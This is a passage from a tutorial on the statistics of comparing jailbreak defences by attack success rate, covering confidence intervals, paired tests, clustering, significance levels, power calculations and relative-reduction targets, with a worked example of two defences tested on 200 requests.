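|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% |
| 2 | −0.4% to 2.4% | 0.3% to 3.6% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| 24 (D) | 7.5% to 16.5% | 8.2% to 17.2% | 7.8% to 17.3% |
| 40 (B1) | 14.5% to 25.5% | 15.0% to 26.1% | 14.7% to 26.2% |

The methods give nearly the same results for D and B1, but their results differ at ASRs of 1% or 2%, which good defences often have. If the true ASR is 1%, the chance that none of 200 attacks succeeds is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. When that happens, the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0% and misses the true value, so its real coverage is at most 87%.

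Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested confidence intervals on simulated evaluations, drawing the true success rate uniformly from 0 to 1. With 100 items, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also fell short of 95%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide. For paired comparisons on small samples, every non-Bayesian interval they tried contained the true difference too rarely.

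They were criticising the advice in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), from which much of the current practice in this area derives. Miller, at the AI company Anthropic, proposed treating an evaluation's questions as a sample from a larger population, reporting a standard error with every score, and comparing models on their question-by-question differences. The standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, which Miller considers adequate when there are many questions. Bowyer and colleagues reply that it is hard to know in advance how many are enough, and that better intervals take no extra effort. They are right for a single ASR, since the Wilson interval takes one line of code. With 200 requests and 38 disagreements, though, the normal-curve and mid-p versions of McNemar's test give p-values that differ by only 0.0001.

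### Overlapping intervals

The difference between D and B1 is significant in both the paired and the unpaired test, even though their Wilson intervals overlap between 15.0% and 17.2%. People often mistake such an overlap for evidence of no significant difference.

Two textbook intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the ASRs exceeds the sum of their margins, 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂), which is 10.0 points for D and B1. An unpaired test needs a gap of only 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or 7.1 points, because chance is unlikely to push the two ASRs to opposite extremes at once. Using the paired standard error lowers this threshold to 5.9 points. The observed gap of 8 points is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap. When textbook intervals don't overlap, the difference is always significant, provided the intervals are correct.

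A chart of ASRs with separate error bars is therefore a poor way to show a comparison. Miller and Arawjo both recommend an interval for the difference in ASR. For D and B1, that interval runs from about 2 to 14 points.

### 1,200 rows from 200 requests

So far the comparison between D and B1 has covered only one attack. If the group pools all six attacks, its results file has 1,200 rows for this comparison, each recording whether B1 failed and whether D failed on one request under one attack. Running McNemar's test on all 1,200 rows would treat them as independent, but they come from only 200 requests. If D's features detect requests about explosives particularly well, for example, D will tend to beat B1 on those requests under every attack.

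Statisticians call this clustering. To see its effect, take the m differences between B1 and D for one request, each with variance s², and suppose that any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Their sum has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρs², so the variance of their mean is

(s²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the amount by which clustering multiplies the variance. With six attacks and ρ = 0.4, it is 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3. The 1,200 rows then contain as much information as 1,200/3 = 400 independent ones, and the true standard error is √3 ≈ 1.73 times the naive one.

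Suppose that D's average lead across the six attacks is 4 points and that the defences disagree on 19% of rows, as they do under the first attack. The naive standard error is 1.25 points (p = 0.001), but the correct one is 2.17 points (p = 0.065).

Adding attacks can't fully make up for this. At ρ = 0.4, the effective sample size from 200 requests stays below 200/0.4 = 500 however many attacks the group runs, whereas doubling the number of requests doubles the effective sample size. The relevant correlation is between the differences in the two defences' outcomes. If a request is easy to exploit, both defences tend to fail on it and the effect cancels, so ρ may be lower for the differences than for either defence's own outcomes.

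Published evaluations can be far more clustered than this example. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,343 attacks on AI agents built from 90 cases, about 15 per case. All the attacks on a case share the same task and aim at the same harmful outcome. If results within a case had a correlation of 0.4, the full set would give about as much information as 200 independent attacks.

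Miller measured the effect on ordinary benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error for one model's score was 1.34 points, compared with a naive 0.44. The correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, but only 1.1 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the design effect by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 mathematics problems and scoring a small model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. The naive 95% intervals did not widen, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. The simple design-effect formula underestimated the growth in standard deviation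 by 13% to 21%, mainly because it ignores that the templates came from a limited pool. The formula is good for planning, but the analysis should use the data's own clustering.

The same problem can affect the requests. If the 200 requests were ten rewordings of each of 20 harmful tasks, the independent unit would be the task, and the sample size would be 20.

### Four ways to allow for clustering

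All four methods start with the difference d in each row, which is 1 if only B1 failed, −1 if only D failed and 0 otherwise.

Miller's clustered standard error works as follows. Subtract the overall mean from every d. Add up the six results for each request, square each request's total, and add up the 200 squares. Then take the square root and divide by 1,200. In symbols, with c for the request and i for the attack,

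SE = (1/n) × √[Σ_c (Σ_i (d_ic − d̄))²].

If the differences for a request tend to have the same sign, their total is large, which makes the standard error large. When every request has the same number of rows, a simpler calculation gives nearly the same standard error. It averages the six differences for each request and takes the ordinary standard error of the 200 averages.

A cluster bootstrap resamples whole requests. The group draws 200 requests at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all six rows of each request it draws. It computes D's mean lead in the resampled data, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval. The method also works for quantities with no simple standard error, but it needs enough clusters. In Qiu's tests, nominal 95% intervals from a cluster bootstrap contained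 the true value 97% of the time with 50 templates, 85% with ten, and 53% with 40 programming tasks from two code repositories. Two hundred requests should be enough, but 20 harmful tasks might not be.

A sign-flip permutation test gives a p-value. If D and B1 are interchangeable, swapping their labels on any request should make no difference to the distribution of results. In each of 10,000 rounds, the group tosses a coin for each request and, on heads, reverses the signs of all six of that request's differences. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the mean lead is at least as far from zero as the real one. The usual formula adds one to both the number of such rounds and the total number of rounds, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001. With a single attack, this test reproduces the exact McNemar test, because only the 38 discordant requests have a sign to flip. The evaluation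 of CounterSteer, a published defence, used a permutation test at the request level. The comparison function that Chandrahas provides flips each item separately, so a user with 1,200 rows needs to average them by request first.

The fourth method is a mixed model, a regression that treats the defences and attacks as fixed effects, whose sizes the group wants to estimate, and the requests as random effects drawn from a population. It handles missing rows and unequal clusters well, but leaving out a term can distort its results. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, the first mixed model, fitted to results on 1,497 exam questions in 14 subjects, had a random effect only for subject. The standard error for the difference between two language models was 1.57 points, about the same as if they had answered different questions. Adding a random effect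 for each question lowered it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from the paired analysis.

Copying that specification for D and B1 would still leave a gap. A random effect that raises both defences' failure rates on a request cancels out of the difference between them, so the model would treat the six differences as independent. It also needs a term that lets D's advantage vary from request to request. In the notation of lme4, a standard package for the R language, one suitable formula is

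failed ~ defence + attack + (1 + defence | request) + (1 | request:attack).

Since the outcome is yes or no, the regression should be logistic. This gives an odds ratio, which the group has to convert back into percentage points.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for mixed models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, the US standards institute (NIST AI 800-3). They evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that mixed models gave similar estimates to simple averaging, with narrower intervals. The added precision depends on further assumptions, such as how question difficulty is distributed. For 200 requests with six rows each, averaging by request is simpler and less likely to go wrong. If the group prefers a mixed model, it can use the clustered standard error as a check.

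### Which population the result covers

A significant result can generalise only over the things that the study sampled and the analysis counted as random.

| Source of variation | What the group has to repeat | What the claim can then cover |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | The test on many requests from one source | New requests of the same kind |
| Sampled replies | The reply to each request | Average behaviour on the tested requests |
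| Training seeds | The training of each defence | The training method, not just one trained copy |
| Models | The whole study on several models | Those models and perhaps similar ones |

Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population those questions represent. Intervals for generalised accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. The group's claim about D and B1 covers untested requests, so it needs an interval for generalised accuracy. Calculating that interval assumes that the 200 requests are like a random sample, but in practice someone usually wrote or selected them.

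A model's replies also vary when it receives the same prompt again. If the group collects K replies per request and averages them, Miller's formula for the variance of one defence's ASR is

[variance between requests + (average variance within a request)/K] / n.

Extra replies reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, where questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second reply cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds. Ten replies to each of 200 requests form 200 clusters, not 2,000 independent observations. McNemar's test already allows for both kinds of variation when there is one reply per request. If there are several, the group should run a sign-flip test on the per-request averages.

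Averaging can help more in a paired comparison, because differences in difficulty between requests partly cancel and most of the remaining noise comes from randomness in the replies. Wang found this on most of the evaluations he studied. On HumanEval, averaging reduced the gap needed for significance from 8 points to between 2 and 4. His evaluations tested whether answers were correct, and jailbreaks may behave differently.

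Miller advises against trying to remove the noise with less compute by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it pick its most likely word every time. In one of his examples, where a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly across true-or-false questions, this triples the variance between questions, which resampling can't reduce. A temperature of zero also changes what the group is measuring, since a real attacker may face a model that runs at a higher temperature.

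Many defences involve training, either of the model itself, as in Circuit Breakers, or of an SAE. A seed determines the random numbers that training starts from, so a different seed gives a somewhat different defence. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. More pairs differed significantly than chance would explain on one benchmark, but fewer did on another. A test across requests can therefore find a real difference between two copies of the same method. If the group trained D once, a p-value of 0.014 supports a claim about that copy of D. To support a claim about the method, the group would need to train D several times and treat each run as a cluster containing all 200 requests.

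The number of models is usually smaller still. Dang and colleagues tested TERM on three, which is more than in many papers, but models picked for convenience aren't a random sample. Pooling their results and computing a p-value across requests would give a conclusion about the average of those three models. Separate results for each model are more informative because they show whether the advantage depends on one of them.

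## Choosing the significance level and the number of requests and runs

D's lead over B1 has a p-value of 0.014, so it is significant at the usual level of 0.05 but not at 0.005, which many statisticians would prefer as the default. The level also determines how many requests the group needs, so the group has to choose both before running anything.

### Where 0.05 comes from

The statistician Ronald Fisher popularised the 5% level in a 1925 handbook, *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*. In a passage reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology, he noted that chance produces a deviation of more than 1.96 standard deviations one time in twenty, and called this a "convenient" place to draw the line. In another passage, quoted in *On Significance (-1949)* (2024), he told readers who wanted a stricter level to use 1 in 50 or 1 in 100. He also regarded a fact as established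 only if a well-designed experiment rarely failed to reach the chosen level, which a single p-value can't show.

The convention is older than the handbook. *On the origins of the .05 level of statistical significance* traces it to around 1900, when researchers expressed chance variation in "probable errors". A threshold of three probable errors is about two standard deviations, which is almost the same as Fisher's threshold.

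Fisher's tests had only a null hypothesis. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson added an alternative hypothesis, which let them calculate the chance of missing a real difference. According to *Statistical Significance Revisited* (Machete, 2026), Fisher was dismayed and accused them of mental confusion. The alternative hypothesis made choosing the significance level, alpha, a trade-off, because with a fixed amount of data a stricter level means more misses. If D's true lead over B1 is 8 points, a test on 200 requests misses it about 25% of the time at 0.05 and 57% at 0.005.

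### The case for 0.005

In *Redefine statistical significance*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017) proposed lowering the default significance level to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries and calling results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". Their main argument is about how many significant results are false.

Imagine 1,000 new defences, each tested once against a baseline. Suppose that 100 of them really help, that the other 900 make no difference, and that each test has 80% power. At an alpha of 0.05, the tests detect 80 of the useful defences and also flag 45 of the useless ones (5% of 900). So 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, are false. At 0.005 only 4.5 useless defences pass, and the false share drops to about 5%. In general, if π is the share of tested defences that really help,

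false share = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + power × π].

The 5% figure holds only if power stays at 80%, which requires about 70% more data. With the original sample size, power drops to about 50% and 8% of the significant results are false, which is still far below 36%.

The results depend heavily on π:

| Defences that really help | False share at 0.05, 80% power | False share at 0.005, 80% power | False share at 0.005, same sample size as for 0.05 |
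|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 6% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 1 in 4 | 16% | 2% | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 5% | 8% |
| 1 in 40 | 71% | 20% | 28% |

Nobody knows π for jailbreak defences. It must also depend on the baseline, since most new defences probably do better than having no defence, and far fewer beat the best existing one. Benjamin and colleagues based their odds of about 1 to 10 on prediction markets and replication results from psychology.

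Benjamin and colleagues also argue that a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there is a real effect, divided by their probability if there is none. Under reasonable assumptions, a two-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 2.5 to 3.4, and 0.005 corresponds to about 14 to 26. One of the bounds they use, which applies when small effects are more likely than large ones, is −1/(e × p × ln p), where e is about 2.718. For D against B1, with p = 0.014, it gives a Bayes factor of at most about 6. If one defence in ten really helps, the odds were 9 to 1 against D before the study and are still at least about 3 to 2 against it afterwards. If half of all defences help, the odds are now up to about 6 to 1 in D's favour.

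In replication studies, findings with smaller p-values have also replicated more often. In psychology, 50% of original findings with p < 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of those with p between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics the figures were 85% and 44%, although from only 16 studies.

### Objections to a lower default

Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, replied that nobody has good enough data to estimate π, or has even said whether it should cover the hypotheses of all of science, one field or one researcher. They also pointed out that the difference in psychology replication rates had a p-value of 0.015, which is only suggestive by the proposed standard. Part of the low replication rate for p-values just below 0.05 could also be due to researchers adjusting their analysis until it reaches that level, which produces many such p-values.

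Machete objects that the formula uses one figure for power, although real effects differ in size and so in how easily a test detects them. The formula also turns an error rate into a probability that the null hypothesis is true, and its result depends on a π that researchers can't measure in practice. Still, Machete's graphs show the false share falling as alpha falls, even after allowing for the lost power. I think the formula is useful for showing what a given π would imply, but much less useful for estimating how many published defences don't work.

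Requiring p < 0.005 for a discovery but only p < 0.05 for a replication also makes the conclusion depend on which study comes first. In *Abandon Statistical Significance*, McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017) imagine two studies of the same effect, one with p < 0.005 and one with a p-value between 0.005 and 0.05. If the stronger study comes first, the weaker one counts as a successful replication. If the weaker study comes first, there is no discovery to replicate, even though the combined evidence is the same.

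Benjamin and colleagues accept that a lower significance level would not fix selective reporting or multiple testing. They cite genetics, where the standard is 5 × 10⁻⁸, as a field that has already adopted a stricter threshold. Lakens and colleagues answer that geneticists still aim for an overall error rate of 5% and use the stricter threshold only to correct for the number of tests. Likewise, in the running example, the Bonferroni correction for 72 tests already puts the threshold well below 0.005.

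### Justifying the level case by case

Lakens and colleagues want researchers to choose alpha for each study and justify it before collecting data. Their best argument is that the harm done by each kind of error varies from study to study. Adopting a useless defence wastes computing power, may make the model refuse more harmless requests, and could displace a defence that works. Discarding a useful one lets through attacks it would have stopped.

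The group can put this in numbers. Call the cost of adopting a useless defence A and the cost of discarding a useful one M. The expected cost per tested defence is

(1 − π) × α × A + π × (1 − power) × M,

where α is the chance that a useless defence appears significantly better. Suppose that one defence in ten has a real lead of a given size, that the rest have none, and that the study has 80% power at a two-sided level of 0.05. The levels that minimise the expected cost are then as follows.

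| Relative costs | Best one-sided alpha | Two-sided equivalent | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a useless defence costs ten times as much | 0.0013 | 0.003 | 42% |
| Equal costs | 0.014 | 0.03 | 73% |
| Discarding a useful defence costs ten times as much | 0.086 | 0.17 | 92% |

Either 0.05 or 0.005 can be defensible, depending on how much harm a false positive would do. A company that can easily switch off a steering vector loses little if the vector turns out to be useless, so it could reasonably accept the looser level. A recommendation that everyone replace Circuit Breakers with D should meet a stricter one.

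The difficulty is that researchers can invent a justification after seeing the p-value. Hemerik and Koning (2024), in *Choosing alpha post hoc*, show what happens if a field accepts both 0.05 and 0.005 and a researcher claims whichever stricter level the result happens to meet. When the null hypothesis is true, the researcher claims 0.005 only after getting p ≤ 0.005, so every test reported at that level is a false positive. To measure the overall damage, they divide the actual error rate at each claimed level by that level, and average over how often the researcher claims each one. The ratio should be at most 1, but here it is

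0.005/0.005 + (0.05 − 0.005)/0.05 = 1.9.

If researchers may set alpha equal to any p-value they find, the average is infinite. This is a reason to avoid both unrestricted choice and a partial move to 0.005. Registering alpha publicly before the experiment solves the problem in both cases and takes almost no effort.

### Dropping the threshold

In 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) issued its first statement on a specific matter of statistical practice. The statement advises against basing scientific conclusions or policy decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. It mentions confidence intervals and Bayesian methods as ways to supplement or replace p-values, but does not reject p-values themselves. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, report that the experts who prepared the statement easily found points of both agreement and "intense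 disagreement".

McShane and colleagues go further and would drop significance as a default standard. They would keep the p-value as one piece of evidence, alongside earlier results, the plausibility of the mechanism, the quality of the data, and costs and benefits. Researchers treat p = 0.049 as a discovery and p = 0.051 as a failure, although the evidence is nearly the same. McShane and colleagues also argue that the usual null hypothesis, a difference of exactly zero with no systematic error, is almost never true. That seems right for defences, since D and B1 alter a model in different ways and it would be strange if their true ASRs were exactly equal.

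A significance threshold also distorts the size of published effects. For example, D needs a 30 to 8 split to reach significance at 0.0007, which is a lead of 11 points. If the true lead is 8 points, every result that passes the threshold will exaggerate it.

The argument about exact zeros is weaker against a one-sided null hypothesis, because "D is no better than B1" could easily be true. Dropping the threshold also doesn't remove the need to choose a level, because a confidence interval has one too, as Hemerik and Koning note. Someone will also eventually have to decide whether to deploy D.

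The president of the American Statistical Association (ASA) set up a task force after a 2019 editorial in one of the association's journals recommended giving up the term "statistically significant", a recommendation that readers might have mistaken for official policy. Benjamini, De Veaux and colleagues (2021) concluded in *The ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* that thresholds help "when actions are required", and that researchers should set them by considering the consequences of wrong decisions. Lakens and colleagues agree on this point.

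A fixed significance level seems worth keeping for the claim that D beats its baselines, because the claim is yes-or-no and readers need to know how often the procedure would produce it wrongly. The group should still publish the exact p-value and the interval of 2 to 14 points, so that a reader who prefers a level of 0.005 can see that D's result doesn't meet it. The running example stays at 0.05.

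### One-sided or two-sided

A two-sided test can detect a difference in either direction, while a one-sided test can detect only that D is better. The exact one-sided p-value for D against B1 is 0.007, half the two-sided value.

The group only wants to claim that D is better, so a one-sided test matches the claim. The usual objection, that a one-sided test makes significance easier to reach, applies if the group keeps alpha at 0.05, because the test then accepts results with a two-sided p-value of up to 0.10. With alpha at 0.025, D has to meet the same threshold as in a two-sided test at 0.05.

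This also affects the false-positive calculation. Of the 45 useless defences that pass a two-sided test at 0.05, only about half will appear better than the baseline, so 22.5 of the 102.5 apparent improvements (22%) are false. The 36% figure applies if you count significant results in both directions, or if you use one-sided tests at 0.05.

Two-sided tests are useful because changing a model's activations can make it easier to attack, and a group that has committed to a one-sided test for a reduction in ASR can't call a large increase significant. The group has to choose between the two tests before seeing whether ASR rose or fell.

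### How few runs limit the p-value

To make a claim about D's training method, the group has to train D more than once. Suppose it trains D and B1 with each of five random seeds, pairs the results by seed, and finds that D has a lower ASR every time. A sign-flip test on the five differences gives p = 0.0625, however large they are.

Under the null hypothesis, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so n seeds give 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of signs. The two most extreme patterns are D winning on every seed and D losing on every seed, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, or 2/32 for five seeds. RealKM (2017) gives a medical example with five pairs of patients, where a new treatment that does better in every pair has a one-sided p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03.

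| Alpha | Fewest seeds, two-sided | Fewest seeds, one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.0125 (four baselines) | 8 | 7 |
| 0.005 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.0007 (72 tests) | 12 | 11 |

These are minimums. With eight seeds, a two-sided test at the 0.0125 level gives a significant result only if D wins on all eight, because a single loss raises the p-value to at least 4/256, or about 0.016. If D has a 90% chance of winning on each seed, it wins on all eight only 43% of the time. Testing each trained copy on more requests measures each difference more precisely, so D is more likely to win on every seed if it is better, but this doesn't lower the minimum number of seeds.

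With five seeds, a paired t-test can give a much smaller p-value than the sign-flip test, because it assumes the differences follow a normal distribution. If D's leads are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 points, the t-test gives p = 0.0003 and the sign-flip test gives 0.0625. The assumption may be reasonable, but five differences are too few to check it.

The exact McNemar test has the same limit, except that it depends on the number of discordant requests instead of the number of seeds. This matters when both ASRs are low. If B1 fails on 4 of 200 requests and D fails on none, only four requests are discordant and p = 2/16 = 0.125. Reaching 0.05 would take at least six discordant requests, all in D's favour.

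### How many requests

Suppose the group is planning the study and wants a good chance of detecting a difference between ASRs of 20% and 12%. (A target for the relative reduction needs a separate calculation.) The number of requests needed depends on the difference, δ, and the share of requests on which the two defences disagree, ψ. In the running example, δ = 0.08 and ψ = 38/200 = 0.19.

The request-by-request differences, defined earlier as 1, −1 or 0, have mean δ and variance ψ − δ². For the normal-curve version of McNemar's test, the number of requests is

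N = (z₁₋α/₂ + z_power)² × (ψ − δ²) / δ².

Here z₁₋α/₂ is the number of standard errors that the observed lead must exceed to be significant, which is 1.96 when alpha is 0.05. The other term adds a margin in case the observed lead falls below the true lead by chance. For 80% power it is 0.84, because a normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20% of the time. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an equivalent formula that uses the correlation between the two systems' outcomes instead of ψ.

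| Alpha | Requests for 80% power | Requests for 90% power | Power with 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 226 | 302 | 75% |
| 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | 320 | 410 | 56% |
| 0.05/72 ≈ 0.0007 | 515 | 627 | 23% |

The exact test is more conservative and needs roughly 30 to 40 more requests for 80% power. If the group gave each defence its own set of requests, it would need 326, 463 or 744 per defence for 80% power at the three levels. Correcting for 72 tests instead of one therefore takes a little more than twice as many requests. The group would need more requests to detect a smaller difference, about 925 for a 4-point lead with the same rate of disagreement at an alpha of 0.05.

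The rate of disagreement is the hardest number to guess. With ASRs of 20% and 12%, it could range from 8%, if D fails only on requests where B1 also fails, to 32%, if they never fail on the same request. At a significance level of 0.05, these two rates require sample sizes of 91 and 385. A small pilot study on separate requests would narrow the range. If the requests come in clusters, the group also has to multiply N by the design effect.

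The difference to use in the power calculation is the smallest one that would matter in practice. Calculating a finished study's power from its own observed difference adds no information beyond the p-value, because both depend on the ratio of that difference to its standard error.

Several common calculators give the sample size per group for two independent groups, and a user with paired data might mistakenly multiply this by one minus the correlation. This leaves out the second system's share of the variance, and Kotawala shows that for small differences the result is about half the right number. With success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, three of the five tools and formulas that Kotawala checked lead to 515 this way, when the correct number is 1,028. For D and B1, the shortcut would give about 110 requests instead of 226. Kotawala doesn't claim that published evaluations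 have made this mistake, only that the tools make it easy.

### When no attack succeeds

A paper may report that a defence stopped all 100 attacks it faced. This is compatible with a true ASR of about 3%. If the true rate is θ and the attempts are independent, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. For n = 100 the limit is 2.95%. This is a one-sided 95% bound, and the upper end of a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is a little higher, at 3.6%.

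The group would need about 300 attempts without a success to show, at the same confidence, that the true ASR is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. A perfect score on 100 requests is also weak evidence that the defence beats a baseline. If B1 let through 3 of the same 100, the exact p-value for the difference would be 0.25.

### How large real evaluations are

Most jailbreak datasets are too small for detecting modest differences between defences. Beyer and colleagues found that commonly used datasets typically have 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often test on a subset, sometimes of only 40 or 50. With 75 successes in 150 attempts, the 95% interval for a single attack success rate runs from 42% to 58%.

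Solving the sample-size formula for the lead gives the smallest lead detectable with 80% power on each dataset. The figures below assume, as for D and B1, that the defences disagree on 19% of requests.

| Dataset | Harmful prompts | Smallest detectable lead at 0.05 | At 0.0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBB-Behaviors | 100 | 11.8 points | 13.8 points |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 6.8 points | 8.1 points |
| HarmBench | 400 | 6.0 points | 7.2 points |
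| AdvBench | 520 | 5.3 points | 6.3 points |

At this rate of disagreement, none of them could reliably detect a 5-point lead, which is roughly what TERM had over its strongest rival. On a 40-prompt subset, the defences would disagree on only seven or eight prompts, so D would have to win nearly all of those to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

Benchmarks of general ability are much larger, but Kotawala found that they are still too small to separate many of the models they rank. Kotawala divided the number of questions in a benchmark by the number needed to detect the observed gap with 80% power at a significance level of 0.05, and called the gap unresolved if the ratio was below 1. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons between models were unresolved. These included all seven gaps of 2 points or less, four of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points, and none of the 23 larger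 gaps. A Bonferroni correction for 40 tests raised the number of unresolved comparisons to 14. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacently ranked models were unresolved.

A lead needs stronger evidence to count as resolved than to count as significant. A ratio of 1 requires a lead of 2.8 standard errors, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.005. Two models on the HellaSwag benchmark differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. The normal-curve test gave p = 0.049 and the exact test gave p = 0.054, but the ratio was about a half. D's lead over B1 is also unresolved, with a ratio of 200/226, or 0.88. Kotawala's figures therefore show that, for 11 of the 40 rankings, a repeat study of the same size would have less than an 80% chance of finding the gap again if the true gap equals the observed one. Those rankings may still be correct, and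 some of the gaps may be significant.

A sample that looks large enough can be too small if the questions are clustered. Resolving one 6.6-point gap on MMLU-Pro would take only 432 questions if they were independent. But most of the gap came from a few subjects, and when Kotawala allowed for clustering within the 14 subjects, the requirement rose to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains. This adjustment also raised the number of unresolved gaps from four to six.

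Researchers have a good reason to use small datasets, because attacks take a lot of compute. Beyer and colleagues estimate that GCG with its default settings takes 256,000 forward passes for each prompt, and that even the more efficient PAIR can take 60,000. A small dataset is enough when the effect is large, and Beyer and colleagues cite an attack whose very high success rate was convincing on 50 prompts. But when a paper uses a subset, other researchers have to rerun every baseline on the same prompts before they can compare their results. And detecting a defence's improvement of 5 or 8 points over a strong baseline takes several hundred requests, however much compute each one needs.

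## Setting and testing a relative-reduction target

With about 60,000 requests, a test could reliably detect a lead of half a percentage point, which is probably too small to justify replacing a defence. A paper may therefore claim a lead of a stated size, such as "at least 20% fewer successful attacks than every baseline". A relative target is convenient because the same figure can apply to attacks and baselines with very different ASRs. But the same relative reduction can be a large or tiny absolute change, and claiming it requires a different test, which usually needs many more requests.

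### One percentage, many absolute reductions

A 20% relative reduction is 12 percentage points if the baseline's ASR is 60%, 2 points if it is 10%, and 0.4 points if it is 2%. The last of these is less than one request out of 200. Thommes (2015), in *An Evaluation of Flexible Summary Measures for the Comparison of Binary Outcomes*, notes that clinical trials with yes-or-no outcomes mostly define a margin on either the relative or the absolute difference. The group has to choose one of these scales for D and state it, because "reduces ASR by 20%" could mean from 60% to 48% or from 60% to 40%.

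A relative figure makes most sense if the defence stops a roughly constant share of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. A defence that stops 40% of them lowers ASRs of 60%, 20% and 5% to 36%, 12% and 3%. These are reductions of 24, 8 and 2 points, so no single absolute figure describes all three, and an 8-point reduction from 5% is impossible.

The fivefold reduction that Saiyed and colleagues found with SAEs is a relative reduction of 80%, which could take an ASR from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. It is the largest reduction they found across four model families, two attacks that use the model's internals and three benchmarks of attacks that don't, so it is not typical.

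Relative figures also depend on whether a paper counts successful attacks or stopped ones. TERM stops 97.00% of attacks and its strongest rival stops 91.86%, so TERM stops 5.6% more. Measured by ASR, TERM's 3.00% is 63% lower than the rival's 8.14%. The absolute difference is 5.14 percentage points in both cases.

### Ratios over small baselines

Suppose baseline B1 fails on 4 of 200 requests and defence D fails on 3. The relative reduction is 25%, which beats a 20% target. One more failure by D would make it 0%, and one fewer would make it 50%. If B1 failed on 40 requests instead, one failure by D would change the relative reduction by only 2.5 percentage points.

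Well-defended models often have very low baseline ASRs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports ASRs for Llama 2, with no added defence, on three groups of harmful requests. They were 2%, 4% and 6% under GCG, and 0% for all three groups under PAIR. A relative reduction from a baseline of 0% is undefined.

Noise in B1's observed ASR also biases the ratio of D's ASR to B1's upward, because an underestimate of B1's ASR raises the ratio more than an equal overestimate lowers it. *Ratio estimators of intervention effects on event rates in cluster randomized trials* includes a correction that depends on the variance of the denominator relative to the denominator squared. If D and B1 are tested on separate sets of 200 requests, the bias is about 2% of the ratio when B1's ASR is 20%, and about 25% when it is 2%. Pairing reduces the bias because the two ASRs share some of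 their noise.

This bias understates the reduction on average. But in a table with many cells, the largest percentage reductions tend to come from the cells with the lowest baselines, where chance has the most effect. Quoting the largest one is therefore likely to exaggerate the benefit.

### Averaging over attacks

The group can combine several attacks by averaging the relative reductions, or by averaging the ASRs first and then calculating one relative reduction. In this invented example the two methods disagree about a 20% target:

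| Attack | B1's ASR | D's ASR | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 57% | 3 points | 5% |
| Second | 40% | 36% | 4 points | 10% |
| Third | 4% | 1% | 3 points | 75% |
| Average of the three relative reductions | | | | **30%** |
| Reduction in the average ASR | 34.7% | 31.3% | 3.3 points | **9.6%** |

Averaging the relative reductions gives every attack the same weight, even one that rarely works. Here the third attack accounts for 75 of the 90 percentage points that are averaged to get 30%. The relative reduction in average ASR instead weights each attack's relative reduction by the baseline's ASR on that attack, so attacks that work more often count for more.

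The average of relative reductions is also lopsided, since a reduction can't exceed 100% but an increase has no limit. If the third attack's ASR had gone from 1% to 3%, its relative reduction would be −200% and the average would be −62%, even though the average ASR would have fallen from 33.7% to 32%.

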